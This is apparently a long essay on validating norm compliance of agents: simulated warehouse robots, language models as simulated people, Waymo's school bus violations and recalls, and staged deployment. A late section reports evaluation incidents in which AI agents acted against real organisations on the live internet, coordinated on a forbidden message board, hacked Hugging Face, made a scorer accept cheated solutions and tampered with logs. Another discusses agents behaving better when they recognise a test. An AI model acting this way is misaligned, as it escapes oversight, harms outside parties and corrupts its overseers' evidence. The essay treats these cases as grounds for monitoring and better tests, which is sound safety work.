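| 2 | 0.2 | 90% | 2 | 100% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 90% | 2 | 100% |
| 20 | 12.2 | 90% | 2 | 100% |
| 50 | 19.3 | 90% | 2 | 100% |

In model B, the rule removes the two offenders after two visits, which ends the problem. In model A, it removes one unlucky robot after another until nearly the whole fleet is gone, and the robots that remain are no better than the ones it excluded. A tester who had checked only the compliance rate could have used either model to advise the manager.

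Gürcan and colleagues distinguish black-box validation, which compares a model's inputs and outputs with those of the real system, from white-box validation, which checks whether each part of the model is accurate. The tester can tell A from B without examining the robots' internal workings by using a more detailed output, each robot's compliance rate. Over fifty visits, the standard deviation of these rates would be about 0.04 in A, from chance alone, and 0.30 in B.

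Some field data already describe individuals. Balke and colleagues cite the finding that 70 per cent of Gnutella users shared no files, which rules out a network in which everyone shares a little. But this finding doesn't show how those users would respond to a sanction. Some may never have heard of the norm and might start sharing after a reminder, while others may want to save bandwidth and start sharing only when they are penalised.

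### Language models as simulated people

Simple rules describe people poorly, so some researchers now simulate people with language models. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues for this approach, citing a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 preregistered experiments on representative samples of Americans. In that study, GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in the experiments' average effects, after a correction for measurement error.

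In 2024, Park and colleagues built simulations of 1,052 individuals and gave each one the transcript of an interview with the person it represented. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if a person repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the simulation would have got 68 per cent right.

Both results are impressive, but they mostly concern people answering questions alone. A test of norms needs people who react to one another over many rounds. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, notes that Park and colleagues' agents did worse in interactive economic games.

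Anthis and colleagues list five problems: too little diversity, bias against or towards particular groups, excessive agreeableness (sycophancy), human-like results from unhuman mechanisms, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. A game illustrates the lack of diversity. Each player asks for 11 to 20 points and receives them, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one point less than the other player. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17, but the language models in one study almost always chose 19 or 20. GPT-4 was also more trusting than people are, and became more so when told that it needed to trust the other player, which may be an example of sycophancy.

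Both distortions could make a norm look better than it is. A population without a stubborn minority is easy to govern, and overly agreeable agents may accept a norm simply because it appears in the prompt. Anthis and colleagues think such simulations are good enough for pilot and exploratory studies now, and that wider use may soon be possible.

Researchers from the older tradition of social simulation are more wary. In *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers*, Verhagen, Wijermans and colleagues (2025) describe both the potential they see and their worries about replacing human participants. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed what researchers had done to validate such simulations. Their database search in March 2025 returned 209 papers. After screening these and following up references, they kept 35 studies in which language-model agents interacted and were meant to reproduce human social behaviour.

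Of the 35 studies, 22 relied mainly on subjective judgement, 15 of them entirely. The judges were researchers, paid online workers or other language models, and in the worst cases a model rated the plausibility of its own output. About half the studies made some objective comparison with outside data, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based models. But most studies ran the simulation only once. A single person classified the papers, and the field has grown quickly since the search, so the exact counts matter less than the overall picture.

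Cost partly explains the single runs. In the review's example, 100 agents each interact 10 times per step for 100 steps, and each call uses 100 tokens of input and 100 of output. A run then cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 with the larger GPT-4.1. Trying ten values of each of two settings, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs, or $5,000 with the cheap model and $100,000 with the larger one. (The review gives half a million dollars for the larger model, which appears to be a slip.)

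### Simulated and human groups in the same game

Comparing simulated groups with human groups in the same game is more informative than asking whether a simulation looks believable. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with nine open-weight models. In each round, players on a network chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. When two neighbours both cooperated, each earned 7 points. When only one cooperated, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator got nothing. When both defected, neither earned anything.

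One network was a regular grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In a second version of each network, the neighbours changed every round. The models behaved very differently, so the researchers continued with the one closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4. The table shows the share of rounds in which players cooperated and how much it varied between players.

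| Network | Human mean | Simulated mean | Human standard deviation | Simulated standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

The simulated groups also reproduced the early fall in human cooperation and its later stability. But in three of the four cases, the simulated players were far more alike than the human players. If identical players each cooperated with a probability of 0.291 in every one of fifty rounds, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.064 in their cooperation rates, close to the 0.069 on the fixed grid. The simulated population was therefore closer to model A than the human population was.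 Giving the agents different personas had little effect.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then replaced 20 per cent of the agents with players that chose at random, as some of the human participants may have done. On the fixed grid, the correlation between simulated and human round-to-round changes rose from 0.276 to 0.469, although the simulated players still responded to their neighbours differently from the human players. The researchers chose 20 per cent after trying several values against the same human data, so the improvement comes from calibration and still needs testing on new data.

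Groups can also reach the same outcome by different means. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents play a public goods game and choose whether to join an institution with sanctions. The paper compares their behaviour with an earlier human experiment. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.71 tokens, and people contributed 18.3. But people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while no model punished more than 0.88 times per reward. Abolishing rewards would remove about 38 per cent of people's sanctions and more than half of every model's, so contributions that match now might then diverge.

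People and agents diverge most clearly in an experiment that did change the sanctions. When people in a public goods game can pay to punish one another, their contributions in the final round rise by about twelve tokens. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the same change lowered language-model agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. People also sometimes retaliate in the round after they are punished, but the agents showed no sign of this. A tester who used these agents to decide whether a human group needs sanctions would get the wrong answer.

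Simulated populations also seem to lack free riders. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), 92 to 100 per cent of the agents on each of three models followed the same cooperative pattern when drawing on a shared resource. Human samples usually contain about 30 per cent free riders, although that figure comes from a different game. None of the 540 agents took as much as possible, even though 141 could stay solvent only by taking a lot, which would have harmed nobody. This may be because the agents followed the cooperative story in their prompts instead of the actual payoffs.

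Bin Tareaf's benchmark, SILICA, is the broadest of these comparisons. It tests twelve open-weight models on five games with published human results, in a total of 9,115 runs. In the public goods game, contributions from eight of the eleven models compared were equivalent to those of people in the first round, but none were by the end of the game. A one-round test would therefore have made most of these models look like good substitutes for people.

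SILICA also includes variants in which the usual human behaviour is no longer advantageous. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and normally neither gets anything if the other refuses. In one variant, a player who refuses gets 40 points, and so should refuse any offer below 40. Only one model, the only one trained to reason, set its threshold at 40. Two moved their threshold part of the way, and two moved it in the wrong direction. Sanctions enforce norms by changing payoffs, so a simulation can't show whether a sanction will work if its agents don't respond to changes in payoffs.

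Some results depended on the wording or layout of the prompt. Listing two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. In the naming game, agents agreed quickly when they all saw the names in the same order. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, seven of eight models took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long to agree, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Fast agreement in such experiments may therefore be partly due to the shared order.

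Many of these models are small, and larger or newer ones may do better. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), all five models, including Falcon 7B and Phi Mini, missed the human cooperation rate. Training a model to be a helpful assistant may also be part of the problem. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used base models, which have not had this training, and gave them long life stories. This brought their behaviour in social dilemmas closer to that of people.

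### Putting people in the simulation

Another way to get realistic behaviour is to let people control some of the agents. Balke and colleagues suggest that the experimenter can instruct people to follow a particular norm, give them tasks that should lead them to behave according to one, or let them bring norms from their own lives. Instructions give the experimenter the most control but provide no evidence about what people would do without them. Letting people bring their own norms provides the most evidence about their behaviour, but the experimenter may not know which norm to look for.

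The main disadvantages are money and time. If twenty people are each paid $15 to control a robot for an hour, a run costs $300. The earlier comparison of two conditions with 16 runs each would cost $9,600, compared with $160 at GovSim's price of $5 a run. At five seconds per decision, a run as long as the 2,000-step pandemic simulation would take almost three hours. The tester also can't restart people from the same seed or erase their memory between runs, so each condition needs new participants.

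A cheaper method is to place one or two people among programmed agents, record how they react to penalties and queues, and calibrate the simulated people to these records. But participants know they are in an experiment. A driver who ignores the loss of ten points in a game may still slow down for a real fine, or may slow down in the game and ignore the fine, so the tester also needs field data.

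### Calibrating compliance on a road

Traffic is a good domain for calibration because road detectors and roadside cameras can record what large numbers of drivers do. In an invented example, a detector on a road with a 50 km/h limit records 10,000 cars in a day, of which 1,800 exceed the limit. Compliance appears to be 82 per cent.

But 4,000 of the cars were in traffic too dense for anyone to speed. Of the 6,000 drivers who could speed, 30 per cent did. A simulation that made each driver speed with a probability of 18 per cent would match the daily total, but it would predict 18 per cent speeding on an empty road at night instead of 30. The tester should therefore calibrate to drivers who were able to violate the norm. The same applies to the aisle, where a robot whose job takes six steps has no reason to overstay.

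Next, the tester needs to know whether the same drivers speed every day. Cameras that read number plates might show that 200 out of 1,000 regular drivers speed on 90 per cent of their clear-road trips, and the other 800 on 15 per cent. The overall rate is still 30 per cent, but this pattern is closer to model B. A rule that bans repeat offenders would then have more effect than a model with identical drivers would predict.

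To simulate a sanction, the tester needs data from before and after a change in enforcement. Suppose a town installs a speed camera and the share of drivers speeding beside it falls from 30 to 5 per cent, but a kilometre further on it is still 28 per cent. Most of the drivers who slow down do so only near the camera. A simulation calibrated only to speeds measured beside the camera would predict that a few cameras could make drivers comply across the whole town.

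| Field data | What the data help to settle |
| --- | --- |
| speeds of cars with a clear road ahead | how many drivers speed when they can |
| the same number plates on several days | whether a few drivers commit most of the violations |
| speeds before and after a new camera | how drivers respond to enforcement |
| speeds a kilometre beyond the camera | how far the response extends |
| speeds on a second road | whether the calibrated values hold elsewhere |

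A before-and-after comparison can still mislead because cities often install cameras after an unusually bad period, when speeding might have fallen anyway. The tester should therefore also look at a similar road without a new camera. The best way to use the second road in the table is to calibrate the simulation on the first road, write down a prediction for the second before its camera goes up, and then compare that prediction with the new measurements.

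Even after a successful test, the data cover only the sanctions that drivers faced. If the fine was always 100 euros, the data don't show how drivers would respond to a fine of 200 euros. The ring-road simulation assumed that its estimates of drivers' preferences were accurate, and field data could check such estimates only near the fines that the city has tried.

### How far a claim can go

How much a tester can claim depends on which checks the result has passed. Bin Tareaf ranks findings on three levels: exploratory, robust to changes in the apparatus, and transferable to people. In SILICA, the formation of conventions was robust, all other findings were exploratory, and none was transferable. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) similarly recommends that researchers state the limits within which their claims hold, mainly because language models tend to produce an "average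 persona" with too little variety.

For a norm-governed system, a claim should specify the agents, the norm, the sanction and the range of conditions. "The robots respect the aisle norm" specifies only the norm. If the warehouse increased its penalty to 300 steps, a defensible claim might be:

- **Agents.** Between 15 and 25 robots use the aisle. At most three of them come from one named outside developer, and the rest run version 4 of the warehouse's own software.
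- **Norm.** A robot must leave the aisle within twelve steps, not counting steps when the exit is blocked.
- **Sanction.** A robot loses priority for 300 steps after at least 80 per cent of overstays and at most 2 per cent of compliant visits.
- **Result.** Robots comply on 93 to 97 per cent of visits.
- **Evidence.** The simulation reproduced three weeks of records from the site, including the differences between robots, and predicted compliance to within 3 points when the penalty changed in the fourth week.

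The number of robots is limited so that the penalty is still in force when a robot at the back of the queue reaches the entrance. If each robot spends twelve steps in the aisle, the last of 25 robots waits 24 × 12 = 288 steps, and the penalty still applies when it arrives. With 30 robots, the last one waits 348 steps, by which time the penalty has expired.

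## What changes when the agents are deployed

The warehouse's claim covers 15 to 25 robots, one outside developer and a penalty of 300 steps. After deployment, the site may lease ten more robots for the Christmas rush, a second developer's robots may arrive, or the manager may shorten the penalty after a complaint. The tester may not learn of these changes until compliance drops.

Many norms are also vaguer in use than in a simulation. *NormGym*'s motivating example is a care home, where a new employee has to learn where to walk without disturbing residents, when someone may change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks. These rules are unwritten, and Wynn and colleagues point out that norms can shift within a single episode of interaction. Sanctions are often silence, avoidance or a refusal to cooperate, which give little information about what the offender did wrong.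 They can also come late. If a care robot makes forty trips through the common room before a nurse passes on a complaint, any of those trips could have caused it.

Traffic law avoids most of these problems. It is written and public, the police enforce it, and developers of driverless cars rely heavily on simulation. Even so, a fleet of driverless taxis repeatedly broke one of the clearest traffic rules during the 2025/26 school year.

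### A stopped school bus

Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code requires a driver who approaches a stopped school bus with its stop signals on to stop and remain stopped, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A violation occurs if the car passes the bus while the red lights are flashing or the stop arm is out. This is easy to check in simulation because the simulator has the state of both at every step.

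Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week. These figures come from *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice with which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation. The notice concerns a Waymo car in Atlanta that stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past its other side while students were getting off.

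Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. These features caused no such trouble until a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as an obstacle to the bus, and the car drove on.

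In this account, two existing norms conflicted and the software gave priority to the wrong one. A change to the prediction software brought them into conflict, and its developers may not have been thinking about school buses. Even a perfect score on the previous version would have been no evidence about the new version, so a tester has to rerun every scenario after each release, including those that seem unrelated to the change.

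| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20 August 2025 | date of the software release |
| mid-September | most of the fleet receives it |
| 22 September | first known violation with this cause |
| 17 October | the regulator opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to deploy a repair |
| 5 to 17 November | the repair reaches all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 cars |
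| 12 January 2026 | another car passes a bus in Austin |
| November 2026 | the regulator starts to investigate whether the repair worked |

All the violations were found during operation on the road. Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known violation, and its engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. A media report prompted the regulator's investigation. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that bus-mounted cameras recorded the violations in Austin.

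The recall form mentions "successful validation" of the repair but doesn't describe the tests involved or any that preceded the August release. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for every relevant test and simulation, including the measures and findings, and for the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

That number would show how rare the fault was. In January 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer spoke of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault between 25 September and 14 November, a little over seven weeks. If there were 3,000 encounters a week, that is about one citation per 1,800 encounters. The rate of violations was probably higher, since a car gets a citation only if someone records what it did. But at one in 1,800, a tester who simulated 300 random encounters would have had only a 15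 per cent chance of seeing the fault, even with a perfect simulator. A search that favoured scenes in which the car waits close to the bus's path might have found it much sooner.

### After the repair

On 20 November, a lawyer for Austin's school district wrote that five violations had occurred since a letter from Waymo dated 5 November. Some may have involved cars that had not yet received the repair. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo disagreed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Four days later, Topka, the director of the regulator's defects office, asked the company whether it would stop driving at those times and whether it planned a recall. In early December, Waymo brought two cars to tests with seven of the district's buses from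 different manufacturers.

The violation of 12 January had a different cause. A Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a question to a human remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus at this stop, four of them before the assistant replied.

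A simulation in which the assistant always answers correctly would not reveal this failure. The scene would also mislead an agent that learns norms by watching others. The agent would see four drivers pass the bus without any sanction, because any citation would come later and go only to the offender.

Phil Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, doubts that Waymo's explanation covers all the cases. He points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car didn't visibly stop or even slow down, so the fault in those cases wasn't a waiting car starting again too early. If he is right, there was more than one fault, which would help explain why the repair didn't end the violations. He also objects to using past mileage as evidence of safety, because Waymo's cars drove most of those miles with other versions of the software, and the August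 release supports this objection.

CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen citations in Austin by late January, at least four of them after the software update. The regulator's later investigation covers 2,895 cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after the repair was complete, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Both can be true, and eight months without a citation is a good sign, although schools were closed for part of that time.

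### Two hundred cars with one driver

Waymo is confident that its cars do better around school buses than people do. Koopman reaches the opposite conclusion from a rough calculation. Waymo's fleet of about 200 cars in Austin had 24 citations, or 12 per 100 cars, while he estimates around 1 per 100 for human drivers. But a taxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car. If it encounters twelve times as many stopped buses, the rates per encounter are equal. A fair comparison needs the number of encounters, which the regulator requested.

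Koopman also quotes a school police official in Austin, who said that about 98 per cent of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Koopman takes this as a sign that the fines work, but it is weak evidence. If every driver had a 1 per cent chance of a citation, about 99 per cent of those cited once would avoid a second citation even if the first had no effect on them.

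Fines work differently on a fleet because its cars share the same software. A citation for one car doesn't change how any car drives until the company changes the program, which then changes them all. Banning cars that repeatedly offend would be pointless, because their replacements would have the same fault. The last car got the repair 56 days after the first known violation, and at two million miles a week the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. A simulation of such enforcement should therefore treat the company as the agent that responds to sanctions, with a delay of several weeks.

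### Rules that change on the road

The law on school buses stayed the same throughout, but other traffic rules change while cars are driving. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two further recalls that Waymo issued in November 2026, one over cars that entered closed freeway lanes and the other over junctions where an officer directs traffic. A lane closure makes a permitted lane forbidden within minutes, and an officer's hand signal overrides the traffic lights.

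In one case, a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. A hand signal has no stated expiration. If the car returns to obeying the traffic light as soon as it loses sight of the officer, it may stop in the middle of the junction, but if it keeps following the last signal, it may drive into traffic that the officer has since waved through. A test of this norm needs runs in which the officer gives a signal, disappears from view, and returns with a different signal.

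California's regulator also revised a norm for the whole fleet when it barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States. This kind of revision is easier to handle because the company receives it in writing. A tester can rehearse it by issuing a ban during a run, when some cars are already on the freeway, and measuring how long the last one takes to leave safely.

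### Agents that got out of their tests

Some recent tests of language-model agents had unintended effects on the real world. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers during a routine evaluation of agents on a cyber security challenge. According to AISI (2026), the institute ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Investigators counted 19 such actions in total. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

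Ten runs in 122 is 8 per cent, but this is the rate for all the models together, not for any particular one. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that there were seven models and names two of them, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If each model had an equal share of the runs and these two accounted for all ten incidents, their combined rate would be about 29 per cent and the rate for the other five would be zero.

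The test's incident rate also doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the institute deliberately made the conditions permissive by allowing internet access and switching off the filters against cyber misuse. Most users never set an agent a hacking task, and those who do will usually face the filters. The rate per session should therefore be much lower, but the number of sessions is much higher. One incident per million sessions would still mean ten incidents in ten million sessions. A permissive test is useful for finding out what agents may do if the safeguards fail, but it can't show how often that will happen.

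A larger incident occurred earlier that month during an evaluation at OpenAI. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at the company investigating it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, coordinating over several days on a message board they were not supposed to have. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says about 1,200 agents used the board, each in its own sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the rest. The agents also worked together on ways to make the evaluation's scorer accept cheated solutions, and tried to tamper with logs.

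Isolation of this kind is regimentation. Test designers who believe that contact between agents is impossible may see no need for a norm against it or a monitor to detect it. Both incidents are good reasons to monitor the boundary anyway. The tester should record everything that crosses it and store the logs where the agents can't change them. Before the run, someone should also try to reach the outside from inside the test environment.

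A leak also affects the statistics. A tester who believes that 1,200 agents are isolated will treat them as 1,200 independent runs. If the agents exchange messages and their results have a correlation of just 0.1, the formula for correlated decisions gives 1,200 / (1 + 1,199 × 0.1), or about 10 independent runs. The tester is also now testing a population, in which habits may have spread from one agent to the rest.

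### When an agent recognises a test

Agents that spend days working on a scorer have evidently noticed that they are being scored, but noticing didn't make the agents at OpenAI behave better. The usual worry is the opposite, that an agent complies because it recognises a test and then behaves differently once deployed.

Suppose, for example, that an agent violates a norm in 1 per cent of the runs it takes to be tests and in 10 per cent of the runs it takes to be real work.

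| | Runs the agent takes for tests | Violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | 80% | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% |
| Real use | 10% | 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1% |

The simulation would show less than a third of the true violation rate. But if the agent broke norms at the same rate whether or not it believed it was being tested, its ability to recognise tests would make no difference. A recognition rate should therefore be reported with how often the agent mistakes real work for a test and how much its behaviour changes when it believes it is in one. An agent that takes everything for a test will recognise every test and still behave the same way in use.

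It is hard to find out whether an agent believes it is being tested. It may write "this could be a test" in its reasoning and then act as it would have anyway, or it may recognise the test without writing anything. Asking the agent can make it suspect a test. The tester can ask a copy instead and keep the answer out of the simulation, as with questions about expectations, but the answer is still only a self-report.

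A more direct method is to change the cues and compare the behaviour. In one version, the prompt mentions a score, the customers have names like "User 1" and every tool works perfectly. In the other, the task is the same, but the prompt doesn't mention a score, the names are ordinary and a tool occasionally times out. If compliance is 97 per cent in the first version and 88 per cent in the second, the cues account for up to 9 points, since some of the drop could come from the tool failures. A third version, with ordinary names and perfect tools, would help separate the two effects.

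Recognition can also make behaviour worse, because an agent that believes it is in an exercise may treat a real company as part of it. This might explain some of the actions in the institute's 10 runs, but the counts alone can't show whether it does.

### From simulation to use

Several steps lie between simulation and full use, and each can reveal faults that the previous one missed. One is replay, in which the tester feeds recorded sensor data to the new software and checks what it would have done. In the school bus investigation, the regulator asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation to at least 30 seconds after it, along with the car's planned path and its predictions about other road users. Such a recording is enough to check whether a new version would still drive on too early, but it can't show what would happen next, because the people in it don't react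 to what the new version does. In the aisle, a robot that left two steps earlier would let the next one in sooner, but in the recording the next robot keeps waiting.

The new software can then run in the real setting without controlling anything. It receives the same data as the software that is driving, and the tester logs every case in which the two would act differently. At one fault per 1,800 encounters, a fleet that met 3,000 stopped buses in a week would have an 81 per cent chance of producing at least one such case. The new version would put nobody at risk during this time, but someone has to read through the differences, most of which will be harmless.

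A limited release gives the new software control of a few agents. This limits the damage, but faults take longer to find. If 5 per cent of the fleet had received the August version, those cars would have met about 150 stopped buses a week, and the fault would have appeared once every twelve weeks on average. The limited release should therefore last for a fixed number of relevant encounters rather than a fixed number of weeks.

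When a population has norms, a limited release also creates a different population from a full release. Two new robots among eighteen old ones are visitors in Melting Pot's sense, and their success doesn't show what will happen when they are the majority. In the earlier example of collapse, three violators had no effect, but adding a fourth ended all compliance. Withdrawing the new software would not have restored compliance, so the last few robots before a suspected threshold should receive the software one at a time.

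A company can also limit the situations in which its agents operate. Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The cars could have avoided scheduled bus stops at the published times, or carried a safety driver near them. The district's demand would have kept the cars off the road for more than eight hours of every school day. Avoiding the stops would have disrupted service much less, but how well it worked would have depended on how accurate the timetables were.

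After deployment, the tester needs a monitor that doesn't depend on the agents' own reports, and someone with the authority to stop the agents. The cameras on Austin's school buses were independent of Waymo and its cars, so they could record violations even when the cars' perception failed. Such cameras cover only the school districts that have installed them.

Each incident should then go back into the test set, which requires knowing what caused it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants these investigations to cover the models involved, the conditions, the active safeguards, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether agents deceived people or colluded. It also wants them to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would remove the cause.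 METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Testers should write a set of related scenarios from each incident. For the bus incident of 12 January, they could vary the make of the bus, the light, the direction of approach, the number of other cars that drive past, the assistant's answer, and how long the answer takes. Writing these scenarios raises the question of what the car should do when the assistant answers "No" but the car's own cameras show a stop arm. The original incident leaves this open, and someone has to decide it before the test can have a correct result.

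### Failures that are too dangerous to test live

Some failures are too dangerous to study outside a simulation. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. According to the company's statement, which Blad quotes, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, while in a model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

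Nobody could test that claim with real children, but a simulation can repeat the scene thousands of times with different distances and speeds. But the result depends on the simulation's assumptions. If the simulated human driver approaches at the same 17 mph, the comparison leaves out drivers who would have slowed earlier on seeing a school, other children and a crossing guard. The regulator is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools, including their speed.

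The same reasoning applies to agents that attack computer systems. The tester can follow an attack on simulated companies in a simulated network to its end without victims, provided the barrier holds. The agents may more easily tell that such a network isn't real, so the tester should compare versions with different cues here too.

Simulation and field data can also be combined. Waymo points out that none of the school bus violations led to a collision. Suppose a simulation found that a car passing a stopped bus hits a child once in 500 passes. At one pass per 1,800 encounters, there would be an average of one collision per 900,000 encounters, or about one every 300 weeks at 3,000 encounters a week. A few months without a collision would therefore be likely even if passing stopped buses were very dangerous.
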